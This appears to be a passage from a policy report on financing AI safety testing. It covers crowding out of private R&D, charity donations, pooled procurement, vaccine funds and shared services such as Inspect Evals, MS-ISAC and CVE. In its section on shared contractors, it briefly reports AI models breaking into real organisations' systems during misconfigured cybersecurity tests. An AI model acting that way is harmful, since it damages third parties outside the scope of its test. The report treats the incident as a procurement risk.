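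Other studies find that public money leads companies to spend more of their own. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied how a company's or industry's privately funded R&D changes in the year after the government gives it more research money. They used data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and on French companies from 1980 to 2015.

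As with highway grants, a simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour either struggling or successful industries. Moretti and colleagues avoided this by using changes in military research budgets, which depend on things like wars, terrorist attacks and who is in power. When a country raises its defence research budget, aerospace companies get a large share of the money and textile companies get almost none. The researchers used each industry's usual share and the change in the national budget to predict how much its defence money would change. They then checked whether private research rose more in the industries predicted to gain most.

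They used the industry shares of the United States and France instead of each country's own figures, so a German decision to favour one German industry would not affect the prediction for Germany. They also checked whether companies were simply preparing to sell more weapons and concluded that this was not a major source of bias.

Moretti and colleagues' preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.518, so 10% more government-funded research leads to about 5% more privately funded research. In American aerospace, they estimate that $3.03 billion of defence research in 2002 produced $1.95 billion of additional private research, a displacement rate of −64%, or strong crowding in. The version they published in 2025 reaches the same conclusion. They also find that public research money in one country raises private research in the same industry abroad.

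An elasticity gives a different dollar figure in each industry. One more public dollar brings in

0.518 × (private R&D ÷ public R&D)

private dollars. Where companies spend twice as much as the government, this is about $1.04, and where they spend half as much, it is 26 cents. Applying the formula to AI testing would be unwise. If developers spent $100 million on testing and CAISI spent $10 million, the formula would predict more than $5 of new private testing for each additional dollar that CAISI received. Nothing in the study supports so large an effect.

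The larger problem is that the study measures only the public money that companies spend on research in their own laboratories, and excludes government laboratories. AISI and CAISI test models themselves, so the defence results are less relevant to their work than to a policy of paying developers to do more testing.

Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons why such money might increase private research. It can pay for a laboratory or training that the company then uses on other projects, it can produce knowledge that helps other companies in the industry, and it can help companies that have trouble borrowing. They also explain that it could reduce private research if the supply of specialised engineers is fixed, because a government project can then hire them only by taking them from private projects.

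Spending figures can also be misleading when staff are scarce. Suppose a government institute hires ten of a developer's 50 biosecurity testers, and the developer raises the other 40 testers' pay by 30% to keep them. The developer now spends 4% more on testers' wages, which looks like crowding in, but it has a fifth fewer testers.

### How often subsidies crowd research out

Fornaro's *The impact of R&D policies* (2026) gives a better idea of what usually happens than one study of defence research can. He reviews about 20 years of work on research subsidies and tax credits and concludes that they generally raise private R&D. He cites a 2014 survey in which around 60% of studies found crowding in, while the rest found crowding out or no clear effect. Another survey found that older studies reported less favourable results than recent ones.

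The average effect may be small, though. Researchers and journals may prefer to publish striking results, and Dimos and Pugh tried to correct for this in a meta-analysis of 52 studies. They rejected crowding out, but found little sign that companies added much of their own money. According to Ugur in *Information asymmetry risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40% to 45% of estimates show either no additional spending or crowding out.

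That share combines two very different results. Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini studied manufacturers in the largest EU countries from 2007 to 2009 and found that subsidised companies neither cut their own research spending in response nor increased it. The displacement rate was about zero, so total research spending rose by roughly the amount of the subsidy. That would disappoint a ministry hoping to stimulate private research, but somebody funding AI safety tests might be quite happy with it.

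The size of the subsidy seems to matter. Ugur and Trushin cite two studies in which crowding out was more likely when the subsidy was either very small or very large compared with the company's own research. If this held for AI testing, a small grant to a large developer would risk replacing money the developer would otherwise have spent itself.

Fornaro also describes a case that looks more like a government testing institute. Starting in the 1970s, Brazil set up public agricultural research centres. They produced additional research on Brazil's own soils and crops without crowding out research at other institutions. This may be partly because they chose neglected subjects, which a testing institute could also do.

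### When charities stop asking

Many independent evaluators are non-profits that rely on donations, and government support might reduce those donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities, most of them in social services. They estimate that each dollar of government grants reduces private donations by about 75 cents.

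The charities responded to the grant by spending less on fundraising. Many managers regard fundraising as a necessary evil, and watchdog groups penalise charities that appear to spend too much on it. Each dollar of fundraising brought in more than five dollars, so small cuts lost a lot of money. Donors' own reactions to the grant mattered less, because most donors probably didn't know about it.

| Effect of a $10,000 government grant | Change in the charity's money |
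|---|---|
| The grant | +$10,000 |
| Donations lost because the charity did less fundraising | −$7,980 |
| Donors' own response to the grant | +$410 |
| Savings on fundraising | +$1,410 |
| Left for the charity's work | +$3,840 |

A simple comparison in the same data shows no displacement, probably because charities that are in demand attract both grants and donations. Andreoni and Payne addressed this by using the seniority of each state's members of Congress to predict its charities' grants. Like Knight's measure of political power in the highway studies, seniority predicts grants only weakly. Their estimate is compatible with displacement from 18% to 134%. The estimate falls to 55% when crime and legal charities are excluded, and rises to 126% when environmental charities are included. Reduced fundraising explains most of the fall in donations in nearly every version.

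Because a funder can see what a charity spends on fundraising, it could address this by requiring the charity to keep up its fundraising, or to raise some new donations for each dollar of the grant. On Andreoni and Payne's figures, a charity that didn't cut its fundraising would keep all of its donations and also gain the $410. If donors themselves had withdrawn the money, such a rule would mostly make the charity work harder for donations it could no longer get.

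AI evaluators seem closer to that second case. A small group of philanthropies funds much of the independent testing of AI, whereas a food bank raises money from thousands of people who never read its accounts. The philanthropies' staff read budgets and will know when a government has started to contribute. The laboratory experiments also suggest that donors cut back more when they know what others have given.

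Where these donors move their money matters more than whether they withdraw it. Suppose a government gives an evaluator $5 million and a foundation then moves $3 million of its own from that evaluator to a new one. Displacement is 60% for the first evaluator and zero for AI testing as a whole. A rule that made the first evaluator win back the $3 million would take it from the second, and both would spend more time writing proposals. A government could ask the main donors about their plans before making the grant, which a programme supporting thousands of food banks could not do.

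### From chip research to AI safety testing

SEMATECH's members and defence contractors did research partly because they expected to profit from it, whereas a safety test rarely gives a developer something new to sell. This weakens the main reasons for crowding in. Publicly funded jet engine research may reveal more projects that the company wants to pay for. A free safety test that finds nothing wrong gives a developer little reason to test further, although one that finds a serious flaw may lead to weeks of additional work. The largest developers can also raise billions from investors, so a lack of money probably isn't what stops them from testing.

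Crowding in is more plausible for tests that protect the developer itself. If public money paid for a team to look for ways of stealing a company's models, the company might well expand the team, because it would suffer much of the harm from a theft. It would have less reason to add its own money to biological weapons tests, which mostly protect people outside the company.

Testing can also delay a release. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 million a day from a new model, and a test costs $1 million and takes ten days. If the test holds up the release, it costs the developer $51 million in total, including lost revenue. A developer with no duty to test may therefore skip it, leaving no spending for a central provider to displace. But if the developer would otherwise run the test, and an institute offers to run it earlier, dropping the in-house version saves $51 million. Displacement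 should therefore be highest for slow tests that someone else can do sooner, although the developer's testing budget would fall by only $1 million. If the institute's test takes just as long, the developer may prefer to refuse it access.

A legal duty to test limits how far a developer can cut its own spending on testing. Suppose the developer would choose to spend $50 million a year, and an institute then provides tests that cost $20 million. As in Irwin and Klenow's model, each dollar of outside work replaces some of the developer's own spending, here assumed to be 60 cents. The developer would then want to cut its spending by $12 million.

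| Legal duty | Own testing before | Own testing after | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $38 million | 60% |
| At least $45 million of its own testing | $50 million | $45 million | 25% |
| At least $60 million of its own testing | $60 million | $60 million | 0% |
| At least $60 million, but the institute's tests count | $60 million | $40 million | 100% |

A duty has no effect if it requires less than the developer would spend after the cut, and it prevents displacement completely if it requires more than the developer would have spent without the cut. But if regulators accept the institute's results as proof that the developer has done its duty, as in the last row, displacement is higher than it would be with no law at all.

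Real laws are more likely to require particular tests than a sum of money, so a developer could comply with the cheapest version of each test. A law could accept outside results for tests of a finished model, which an institute can do about as well as the developer. It could still require the developer to test its own internal safeguards, which most outside evaluators have had no way to examine.

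## Studies of pooled procurement: prices, savings and who stays out

A hospital or city council has a far smaller testing budget than a leading developer and may not be able to pay for a good test on its own, but several of them can buy one together through pooled procurement. Because users pay for what they get, this removes the most obvious way of free-riding on a central service. It still affects local budgets, because a body that pays less for the same test has to decide what to do with the money it saves. Governments have long bought medicines, medical devices and office equipment this way. Economists have good evidence on the prices governments paid, but much less on what governments did with the savings.

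### Four ways of buying together

In the simplest form of pooled procurement, buyers tell each other what they paid but still purchase separately. In joint negotiation, they bargain as a group and then sign separate contracts on the same terms. Under a framework contract, a central agency agrees prices and conditions with a supplier for a fixed period, and members place their own orders as needed. The most centralised form is a single buyer that places the orders, pays the supplier and distributes the goods.

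Countries often combine these forms. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, report that the public sectors in Tunisia and Zambia buy medicines through a central medical store. The Philippines, Serbia and South Africa use framework contracts for some medicines and leave local health bodies to buy others.

All four forms could work for AI testing. Hospitals could compare the quotes they get from testing firms, or negotiate jointly with one firm. A framework contract could fix the daily rate for a red team that any city council could hire. A central buyer could commission a shared evaluation suite and give every member a copy. Centralising more of the work avoids more duplication but gives each member less say over what it gets.

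### Six buyers and one test suite

Suppose a test suite costs £600,000 to build and £20,000 per run. If six public bodies each build their own and run it once, they pay £620,000 each, or £3.72 million in total. If they build one suite together and each runs it once, they pay £120,000 each, or £720,000 in total, and save the £3 million cost of building five more suites.

If two of them leave and rely on the results that the others publish, the remaining four have to pay £170,000 each.

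| Members | Total cost | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | £720,000 | £120,000 |
| 5 | £700,000 | £140,000 |
| 4 | £680,000 | £170,000 |
| 3 | £660,000 | £220,000 |
| 2 | £640,000 | £320,000 |
| 1 | £620,000 | £620,000 |

As with membership dues, departures can make the pool collapse even if all six bodies would gain from keeping it. Suppose the suite is worth £150,000 to each of them. With six members, each is £30,000 better off. If two leave, the other four would each pay £20,000 more than the suite is worth to them, so they have reason to leave too. Nobody then has a suite, because nobody is willing to pay £620,000 alone.

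Collecting the money early gives members less reason to leave. If all six pay £100,000 before anyone starts writing questions, a member that leaves later saves only the £20,000 for its own run. But the pool will need more money when questions leak or become too easy for newer models, and members can leave each time they are asked to contribute again.

The two bodies that leave also lose something if the suite tests how each body has connected a chatbot to its own records, because they can then make little use of the other bodies' results.

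### Prices fall less when there are few suppliers

In the example, the whole saving comes from avoiding duplicated work. A pool may also get a lower price by buying in bulk or bargaining harder, and most procurement studies measure this effect.

Dubois and colleagues collected sales data from 2015 to 2017 on 40 medicines in seven low- and middle-income countries, including three South African provinces and the Indian state of Kerala. In some of these countries, the same medicine reached patients through several channels in the same year, so the researchers could compare what central public, local public and private buyers paid for it.

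Central buyers paid about a third less for the same product. But governments may choose to centralise the medicines that offer the biggest savings, so central buying may not explain the whole gap. After trying to correct for this, Dubois and colleagues estimated the saving at about 15%. They couldn't separate the effects of stronger bargaining and bulk discounts. No country introduced central buying during the three years studied, so they also couldn't compare prices before and after.

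The saving also depended on how many suppliers there were. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A single supplier gives an index of 100%, two equal suppliers give 50% and three give 33%. Dubois and colleagues estimate that the advantage of central buying disappeared at 46%, and about a fifth of the markets were more concentrated than that. The exact threshold is uncertain, because it was 87% without the correction for governments' choices. In both estimates, the saving shrank as suppliers became fewer.

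Specialised AI testing has few suppliers. If METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular each had a quarter of the market for private evaluations, the index of market concentration would be only 25%. But the firms test for different things. A buyer looking for a biosecurity test may find only one or two that can do it well, so a pool of hospitals couldn't credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

Pooling might raise the price when there is only one supplier. Suppose one firm has written the £600,000 suite and is selling it to six hospitals. A hospital that negotiates alone can argue that the firm will have the other five as clients anyway, so serving one more costs only £20,000. If all six negotiate together, the firm will have no clients if the talks fail, and the group has to offer enough to cover the whole £720,000. Dubois and colleagues cite models in which a group pays more than separate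 buyers for similar reasons. Their own model predicts lower prices whatever the supplier's costs, because it assumes that buyers have no bargaining power until they pool.

International pools may do better than national ones against strong suppliers. *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) examines medicines for major infectious diseases in 106 developing countries from 2007 to 2017. It finds that pooling between countries lowered prices most for small buyers and in concentrated markets, while pooling within a country worked best for large buyers and in more competitive markets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dubois and colleagues, who studied buying within countries. For AI testing, Wang and Zahur's results suggest that a small country would gain more from pooling with other countries than from pooling its own hospitals.

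### Lower prices for buyers outside the contract

Italy set up a central purchasing agency, Consip, in 2000. It negotiates framework contracts for ordinary goods such as laptops, paper and phone services, and public bodies order through these contracts. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) used Consip's introduction to study why some public bodies paid much more than others for equivalent goods.

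Bandiera and colleagues distinguished active waste, which benefits the official, as a bribe does, from passive waste, which has causes such as red tape or poor purchasing skills. An official who was taking bribes would want to avoid the central purchasing agency, but the bodies that had been paying the most were more likely to use it. The researchers attributed 83% of the waste to passive causes. Central government bodies also paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous ones.

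Bodies that bought through Consip paid 28% less than those that didn't. Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, later found that Consip had also lowered prices on purchases made outside it, by 22%. They studied purchases of 13 types of goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. Consip entered different markets at different times, so they could compare what a body paid for a good, such as laptops, before and after Consip's first contract for it, while allowing for price changes that affected all goods.

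There are two likely explanations. Buyers might have bargained with suppliers by threatening to order from Consip instead, or they might have learned from Consip's published price what a laptop should cost. The threat works only while a central contract is open, whereas the information remains useful afterwards. Central contracts lasted about five quarters on average, but outside prices stayed low for at least 11 quarters and didn't rise when the first contract ended. Lotti and colleagues therefore conclude that information mattered more. The savings came mostly from complicated products such as projectors and fax machines, and from the bodies that had previously paid the most.

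AI tests are much more complicated than projectors, and many hospitals have never bought an AI test. A public list of what testing firms charge and what each test covered could help these hospitals even if they never joined a pool. The list would cost little to run, and nobody would lose when others used it. The main risk is that a few suppliers could use it to keep their prices in line with one another.

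The outside savings also change the estimate for Consip's own customers. Bandiera and colleagues had compared these customers with bodies whose prices were also falling because of Consip, which made the benefit of joining look too small. When Lotti and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated direct saving rose from 28% to 37%. When they also allowed for each product's brand, it fell to 20%, so a large part of the apparent saving came from buying different brands. If this can happen with laptops, it could also happen with AI tests, so a hospital should be careful about assuming that a cheaper test is the same test at a lower price.

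### Who stays out, and why

Many Italian public bodies continued to buy for themselves. In Lotti and colleagues' data, ministries made 47% of their purchases outside Consip and universities made 80%, though in some cases no central contract was open at the time. The share bought outside Consip ranged from 13% for landline phone contracts to 96% for office chairs, possibly because phone service differs little between providers, while buyers may have strong preferences about chairs.

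These bodies paid for their own chairs, so they weren't free-riding as the two leavers in the test-suite example were. They benefited from Consip's price information, but Consip's customers paid no more as a result. Consip handled about 40% of Italian public demand for these goods, which was enough to get good prices. A test suite has a much higher fixed cost relative to the cost of each use, so those who stay lose much more when others leave.

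Some buyers stay out because they have found a better deal. SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, surveyed 72 municipalities with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants and held focus groups with their procurement managers. The managers said they used the national frameworks when these were cheaper, and otherwise treated the framework price as a maximum when negotiating for something that suited them better. Their accounts probably make some of these decisions look more careful than they were.

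Others stay out to keep control. *Procurement Centralization in the EU* examines all Italian public contracts from 2015 to 2017, when new rules were forcing many public bodies to buy centrally. Bodies that expected to lose the right to sign their own contracts brought purchases forward and split them into lots small enough to escape the rules. When they could choose which central body to join, they chose the smallest kind. These tactics offset part of the benefit of centralising.

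Splitting a purchase into smaller contracts to stay below a limit could do more damage to AI testing than to office supplies. A hospital that buys 300 chairs in three lots may pay a little more but still gets 300 chairs. If it splits an AI test among three firms, each might examine one part of the system and miss a fault in how the parts work together. A rule based on the type of test would be harder to evade than one based on contract size.

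### Delivery times and large suppliers

A lower price could come with slower delivery or fewer suppliers. From 2016, Italian hospitals had to buy certain medical devices, such as stents and pacemakers, through central purchasing bodies for contracts above a set value. Clark, Coviello and De Leverano (2024), in *The impact of centralization on procurement outcomes and market structure*, compared these devices with others that hospitals could still buy themselves. Their data covered 176,062 orders from all 17 hospitals and health units in Lazio, the region around Rome, and included the exact model, price, order date and delivery date.

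Prices of the centralised devices fell by 14% relative to the others, and Clark and colleagues found no significant effect on delivery times. *Centralized Procurement and Delivery Times*, an earlier version of the study by Coviello, De Leverano and Clark, reported 15% lower prices but about 20% longer delivery times. The price result is therefore more dependable than the delivery result.

The number of suppliers rose because the purchasing bodies had divided large contracts into lots so that more than one company could win. All of the increase came from large companies, whose share rose by 7.4%. Clark and colleagues worry that if small companies can't win these contracts, they may leave the market, reducing later competition. An AI testing pool should take this risk seriously, because a new testing firm with ten staff can examine one hospital's note-taking tool but probably can't bid for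 a national contract. The firm that wins may then have few rivals when the contract comes up for renewal.

### Where the savings went

In Lazio, hospitals ordered the same quantities of medical devices as before, so a hospital that had been spending €1 million on the centralised devices would have had about €140,000 left over. Clark and colleagues didn't trace what happened to the savings, which could have paid for nurses, reduced a deficit or gone back to the regional government.

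*Savings from public procurement centralization in the healthcare system* (Ferraresi, Gucciardi and Rizzo, 2021) uses the accounts of 144 Italian local health authorities from 2003 to 2012. Regions created central purchasing bodies in different years, so the researchers could compare authorities that had access to one with those that didn't yet. Local health spending per resident fell by 2% to 8%. The saving was smaller after six years but had not disappeared.

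Ferraresi and colleagues found no significant change in residents' death rates or hospital discharges for seven groups of diseases, including cancer and diabetes. These crude measures would miss a longer wait or a less comfortable hospital bed. The fall in spending came from areas with weak institutions. Spending fell by about 5% where the control of corruption was below the Italian median. The fall elsewhere was 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

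The health authorities thus spent less overall, so they can't have put all of the savings into other purchases. A health ministry that wants more AI testing shouldn't expect hospitals to put the money they save on one test into another unless it asks them to.

Data on medicines suggest that buyers sometimes do spend savings on more of the same product. Dubois and colleagues estimate that when a medicine's price falls by 1%, central public buyers purchase about 0.7% more of it. At that rate, a buyer that had been spending £100 and gets a 15% discount would buy about 12% more medicine and spend roughly £96, so about £11 of the £15 saving would go back into the medicine. The estimate is imprecise, and the true amount could be £3 or the whole £15. Many patients in these countries go without medicines they need, whereas a Lazio hospital was probably already fitting a pacemaker in everyone who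 needed one.

In AI testing, most hospitals are likely to resemble the buyers of medicines, because some useful tests are beyond their budgets. A hospital that would never have paid £620,000 for a test suite has no savings to spend elsewhere when it joins a pool, and the £120,000 it pays to join is new spending.

If a body really was paying £620,000, the pool's agreement could require it to reinvest part of its saving. A body that spent £100,000 of its £500,000 saving on tests with its own data would pay £220,000 in total, £400,000 less than before. Its testing budget would fall by 65%, but it would have a new local test as well as the old one.

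### Vaccines: lending capital and raising the users' share

Pools also have to decide who pays first. Suppliers want to be paid on delivery, but a public body may have to wait for its budget. The Pan American Health Organization, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, has used a revolving fund for vaccines to deal with this problem since the late 1970s.

Governments tell the fund how many doses they will need. The fund combines their orders, negotiates with manufacturers and can pay the manufacturers from its own capital. Each government then repays the fund, normally within 60 days, and adds a fee of a few per cent that helps build up the capital. If every loan lasts 60 days, £1 million of capital can support about £6 million of purchases a year. Participating governments were expected to have a vaccine line in their national budgets, which made it easier to see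 whether they were cutting their own spending.

The fund lends money rather than giving it away, so a government that wants vaccines has to pay for them. Governments in the region do pay for most of their vaccines, but many are richer than the countries that depend on vaccine aid, so this doesn't prove the fund raised their spending.

A revolving fund for AI testing would work well for individual runs, which each user can pay for after receiving the results. The cost of writing the tests is harder to cover. Vaccine manufacturers recover their development costs through the price, so a vaccine fund doesn't need to cover them separately, but a public test suite would need a surcharge. If six members each ran the suite four times a year for five years, recovering the £600,000 cost of writing it would add £5,000 per run, or 25% on top of the £20,000 running cost. A member could reduce its share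 by testing less often, which would defeat the purpose of the pool. It would be better to charge for writing the suite separately, as a fixed annual fee.

Gavi, an international alliance founded in 2000, helps more directly by using donors' money to buy vaccines for poor countries. Since 2008, it has required most of them to pay part of the cost. Under rules that took effect in 2016, the poorest countries paid $0.20 per dose, while those with somewhat higher incomes paid an amount that rose by 15% a year. Once a country's income passed a threshold, its share rose to the full price over a period that was originally five years and later extended to eight.

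Under Gavi's method, a national institute that uses £1 million of a shared red-teaming facility's time each year might start by paying 10% of the cost. Its annual bill would rise from £100,000 to about £200,000 over five years, then by £100,000 a year for eight years until it paid the full £1 million. A finance ministry could plan for these increases, but the institute's budget would have to grow quickly just to keep the same service.

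How a charge is calculated matters as well as its size. A country that pays $0.20 per dose pays the same for a $2 vaccine as for a $10 one, so it has no financial reason to choose the cheaper one. If it pays 10% of the price, the cheaper vaccine saves it $0.80 per dose. Users of a subsidised testing service should likewise pay a share of the price instead of a flat fee, so that they don't order a week of red-teaming when an automated test would be enough.

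Countries' payments to Gavi's programme have grown, as the rules required. Their total spending on vaccination may not have risen, since a government could find the money by cutting spending on its own clinics. As with other health aid, the effect on a government's spending depends on what it would have spent without help.

*Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman, Kenny and Sandefur, 2019) compares countries just below Gavi's original eligibility limit, an annual national income of $1,000 per person, with otherwise similar countries just above it. For cheap vaccines that already existed, Gavi's aid displaced other vaccination efforts and didn't raise vaccination rates. For some newer and more expensive vaccines, rates rose substantially with little displacement, though these results were statistically fragile. The findings apply only to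 countries near the limit, and the poorest countries may have responded differently.

This is probably because governments near the line would have bought the cheap vaccines anyway. A central provider should therefore expect a lot of displacement if it offers hospitals a free version of a cheap, widely available AI test, and much less if it offers a specialised test that few hospitals could buy.

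The Center for Global Development's *Pooling Is Not a Panacea* (2019) warns that countries that outgrow donor support lose access to the donor's purchasing system as well as its money. Unless they find another way to combine their orders, they may pay more per dose just as they start paying for every dose. An AI testing programme could avoid this by letting users stay in the pool at full price after their subsidy ends.

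Donors may also find it hard to stop paying. Nigeria was due to finish its transition from Gavi's support in 2021, but in 2018 Gavi's board extended it to 2028 because so many Nigerian children were still unvaccinated. The extension was probably right for the children, but it also gave other governments reason to think a deadline may move if they aren't ready. A testing institute would face a similar problem if a hospital's free tests ended and it had no budget of its own.

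### When everybody relies on one contractor

Procurement works best for things that the buyer can check. A laboratory can find out what is in a tablet, and a pacemaker has a model number. If an AI testing firm reports that it found nothing wrong, the buyer may not be able to tell whether the model is safe or the test was poor. A pool that always chooses the cheapest bid could end up with tests that rarely find anything, and its members might take that as a sign that the models are safe.

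Before awarding a contract, the pool could test whether bidders can find planted faults. A single hospital might not be able to afford an expert to design such a trial, but six hospitals could split a £60,000 bill at £10,000 each. Being able to run this trial may be a better reason to pool than a lower price.

When hospitals share a contractor, its mistakes also affect all of them. Suppose any contractor has a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model that all six hospitals use. The chance that the flaw is missed at every hospital is one in 20 if they share a contractor, but about one in 64 million if each hires a different one and the contractors' mistakes are unrelated.

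Two contractors would give the hospitals most of the protection of six, since the chance that both miss the flaw is one in 400. If the pool commissioned two suites at £600,000 each and every hospital ran both, each hospital would pay £240,000. That is twice the cost of sharing one suite but still less than 40% of the cost of acting alone. The real benefit would be smaller than these odds imply, because testing firms borrow one another's methods and hire from the same small group of experts, so they tend to miss the same things. The pool could choose firms with different methods, even if one charged more.

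A contractor's mistake can also cause harm directly. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests run by the contractor Irregular, which has tested models for more than one leading developer. If a pool's only contractor made such a mistake, every member might have to stop testing until the contractor fixed it. A second contractor already familiar with the members' systems could continue the most urgent tests in the meantime. The pool's contracts should require contractors to show before each run that the test system can't reach outside networks, and to tell all members immediately if something goes wrong.

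## Case histories: shared digital services when funding falls short

Inspect Evals is a free collection of AI tests that AISI, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute started in 2024. Its maintainers appealed for money in 2025 on Manifund, a charitable funding website. They listed AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND among the collection's users. Testers use it to check that they have connected a new model properly, to see whether a surprising result is plausible, and to get working code for their own tests.

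The maintainers wanted $50,000 to run the collection properly for three months. Many of the organisations that relied on it could easily have afforded that.

### Inspect Evals: more tests than its staff could maintain

AISI had been paying Arcadia Impact to manage the collection since January 2025. For September to November, the maintainers expected about £53,000 from AISI. At that rate, AISI would pay roughly £212,000 a year, about 0.3% of its budget. The maintainers had asked for enough to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but got enough for only 1.2. They attributed the shortfall to budget constraints and a new requirement to take 20% VAT out of the contract's value.

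Repairs were likely to suffer first. The maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports and submitted code within three days. They calculated that meeting this target 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week, and they expected to have fewer than 45. Volunteers wrote many of the tests, but the maintainers had to review each new one and keep it working.

Users also told the maintainers that they didn't trust some of the tests and did their own quality checks before using them. A faulty test might crash, or it might run to the end with a badly configured tool and produce a wrong score that nobody noticed.

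Suppose it costs £2,000 to check one test thoroughly. If ten organisations each do it, they spend £20,000 on work that the maintainers could have done once for £2,000. Researchers studying testing budgets would find that users kept spending on testing after they got the free collection. They could easily conclude that central funding had displaced little local spending, when part of that spending was going on checking the collection itself.

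The appeal reached its target. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a philanthropic budget he managed. Other donors gave the rest. Both men thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn said the work deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

The maintainers wrote this account to raise money, and AISI may have had good reasons for not paying for more staff. But five AISI employees wrote statements praising the collection, and one called it "core to the work I do". The people who use a shared resource may value it highly but have no control over its budget.

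CAISI looks more like a free-rider. It had based its version of a hacking test on code from the collection, and two of its staff sent the maintainers detailed feedback. The appeal mentions no payment from CAISI, although $50,000 is only 0.5% of its annual funding. But an American government office may have no easy way to send a small sum to a British non-profit.

The collection had more than 70 tests in July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and more than 120 by spring 2026. On 8 May 2026, it stopped accepting code for new tests because keeping so many reliable and compatible in one package was "not sustainable", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Contributors now host new tests themselves, and Inspect Evals lists them. Most quality checks inform users about a test but don't keep a poor one off the list.

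By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London non-profit, was maintaining the collection. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), only approved contributors can now submit changes to the collection's code. Anyone else can report faults and send records of the run.

The maintainers give technical reasons for these changes and don't mention money. Other open software collections have made the same changes when they grew too large, so a bigger budget might only have delayed them. But the changes do shift work from the centre to contributors, who have to maintain what they write, and to users, who have to decide which tests to trust.

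Four other shared services show what can happen when central money runs out or nobody wants to pay first. We can learn from their histories how users react and what the warning signs were. We can't use them to estimate how often shared services get into trouble, because those with steady funding rarely make the news. We also can't use them to work out what users would have spent if the central service had never existed.

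### MS-ISAC: from free to paid membership

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns American state and local governments about attacks on their computers, blocks connections to harmful websites and helps them respond to break-ins. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. Federal support began in 2005, and members paid nothing, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026).

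In March 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a $10 million cut to its funding for MS-ISAC, a cyber information-sharing center. CISA ended its support completely on 30 September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program* reports that the Center for Internet Security spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going between the cut and the end of support. The Center then started charging for membership.

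Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* gives the membership figures before and after.

| MS-ISAC members | When federal funding ended | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | 18,518 | About 2,700 |
| Local bodies covered by their state's payment | None | 2,895 |
| Total | 18,574 | 5,618 |

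About 70% of MS-ISAC's members had left. The number of local bodies with their own membership had fallen to about 15% of its previous level, and some of those had discounts or free places. State governments preserved much of the remaining membership by buying memberships that covered their local bodies. Fifteen states had done this, up from eleven in February, when StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) appeared.

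Free places didn't bring everyone back, though. Texas's membership was open to more than 6,000 public bodies, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*, yet all fifteen states together had only 2,895 covered members. Many eligible bodies apparently hadn't joined, perhaps because they didn't know about the offer or had nobody to use the service.

The exodus is weak evidence that the free service had displaced very little local spending. If towns had cut their own budgets because Washington was paying, they should have restored some of that money when Washington stopped. But nine months is a short time for budgets to adjust. In Gordon's study of school grants, local governments took up to three years to adjust fully. Some of the towns that left may also have bought protection from other suppliers.

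The Center for Internet Security's own figures on intrusion sensors are another sign that displacement was limited. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that the number of federally funded sensors had stayed at about 200 since mid-2021, while the number bought by members grew by 68%. With just over 1,100 sensors in total, the number bought by members must have risen from roughly 540 to 900. Free membership hadn't stopped local governments from spending more on security. But because the number of federal sensors didn't change, we can't tell from these figures how members would have reacted to more of them.

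The remaining members share the cost of a smaller service. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Center for Internet Security cut MS-ISAC staff and replaced a staff-led welcome session with an automated tour. The center's chief executive, John Gilligan, said the threat information was as good as before. He has an interest in saying so, but the number of sensors had fallen only slightly. The members that left may have been mostly small organizations that supplied little data.

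Senator Mark Warner wants taxpayers to fund the service again. MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* puts the cost at $50 million a year, starting in fiscal 2027. If the centre regained all of the roughly 19,000 organisations that Warner says it used to serve, the funding would come to about $2,600 a year for each.

### CVE: a one-day scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives numbers to software flaws so that software companies, security firms and governments can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Anyone can use the catalogue for free. CISA pays for it, and MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, runs it. Hundreds of companies and other organisations also assign numbers at their own expense.

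On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the expiring contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted eleven months.

Some users prepared to do without the central service. A member of the CVE board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the catalogue. Luxembourg's computer emergency team launched its own numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The European Union was also developing a system, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved a block of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

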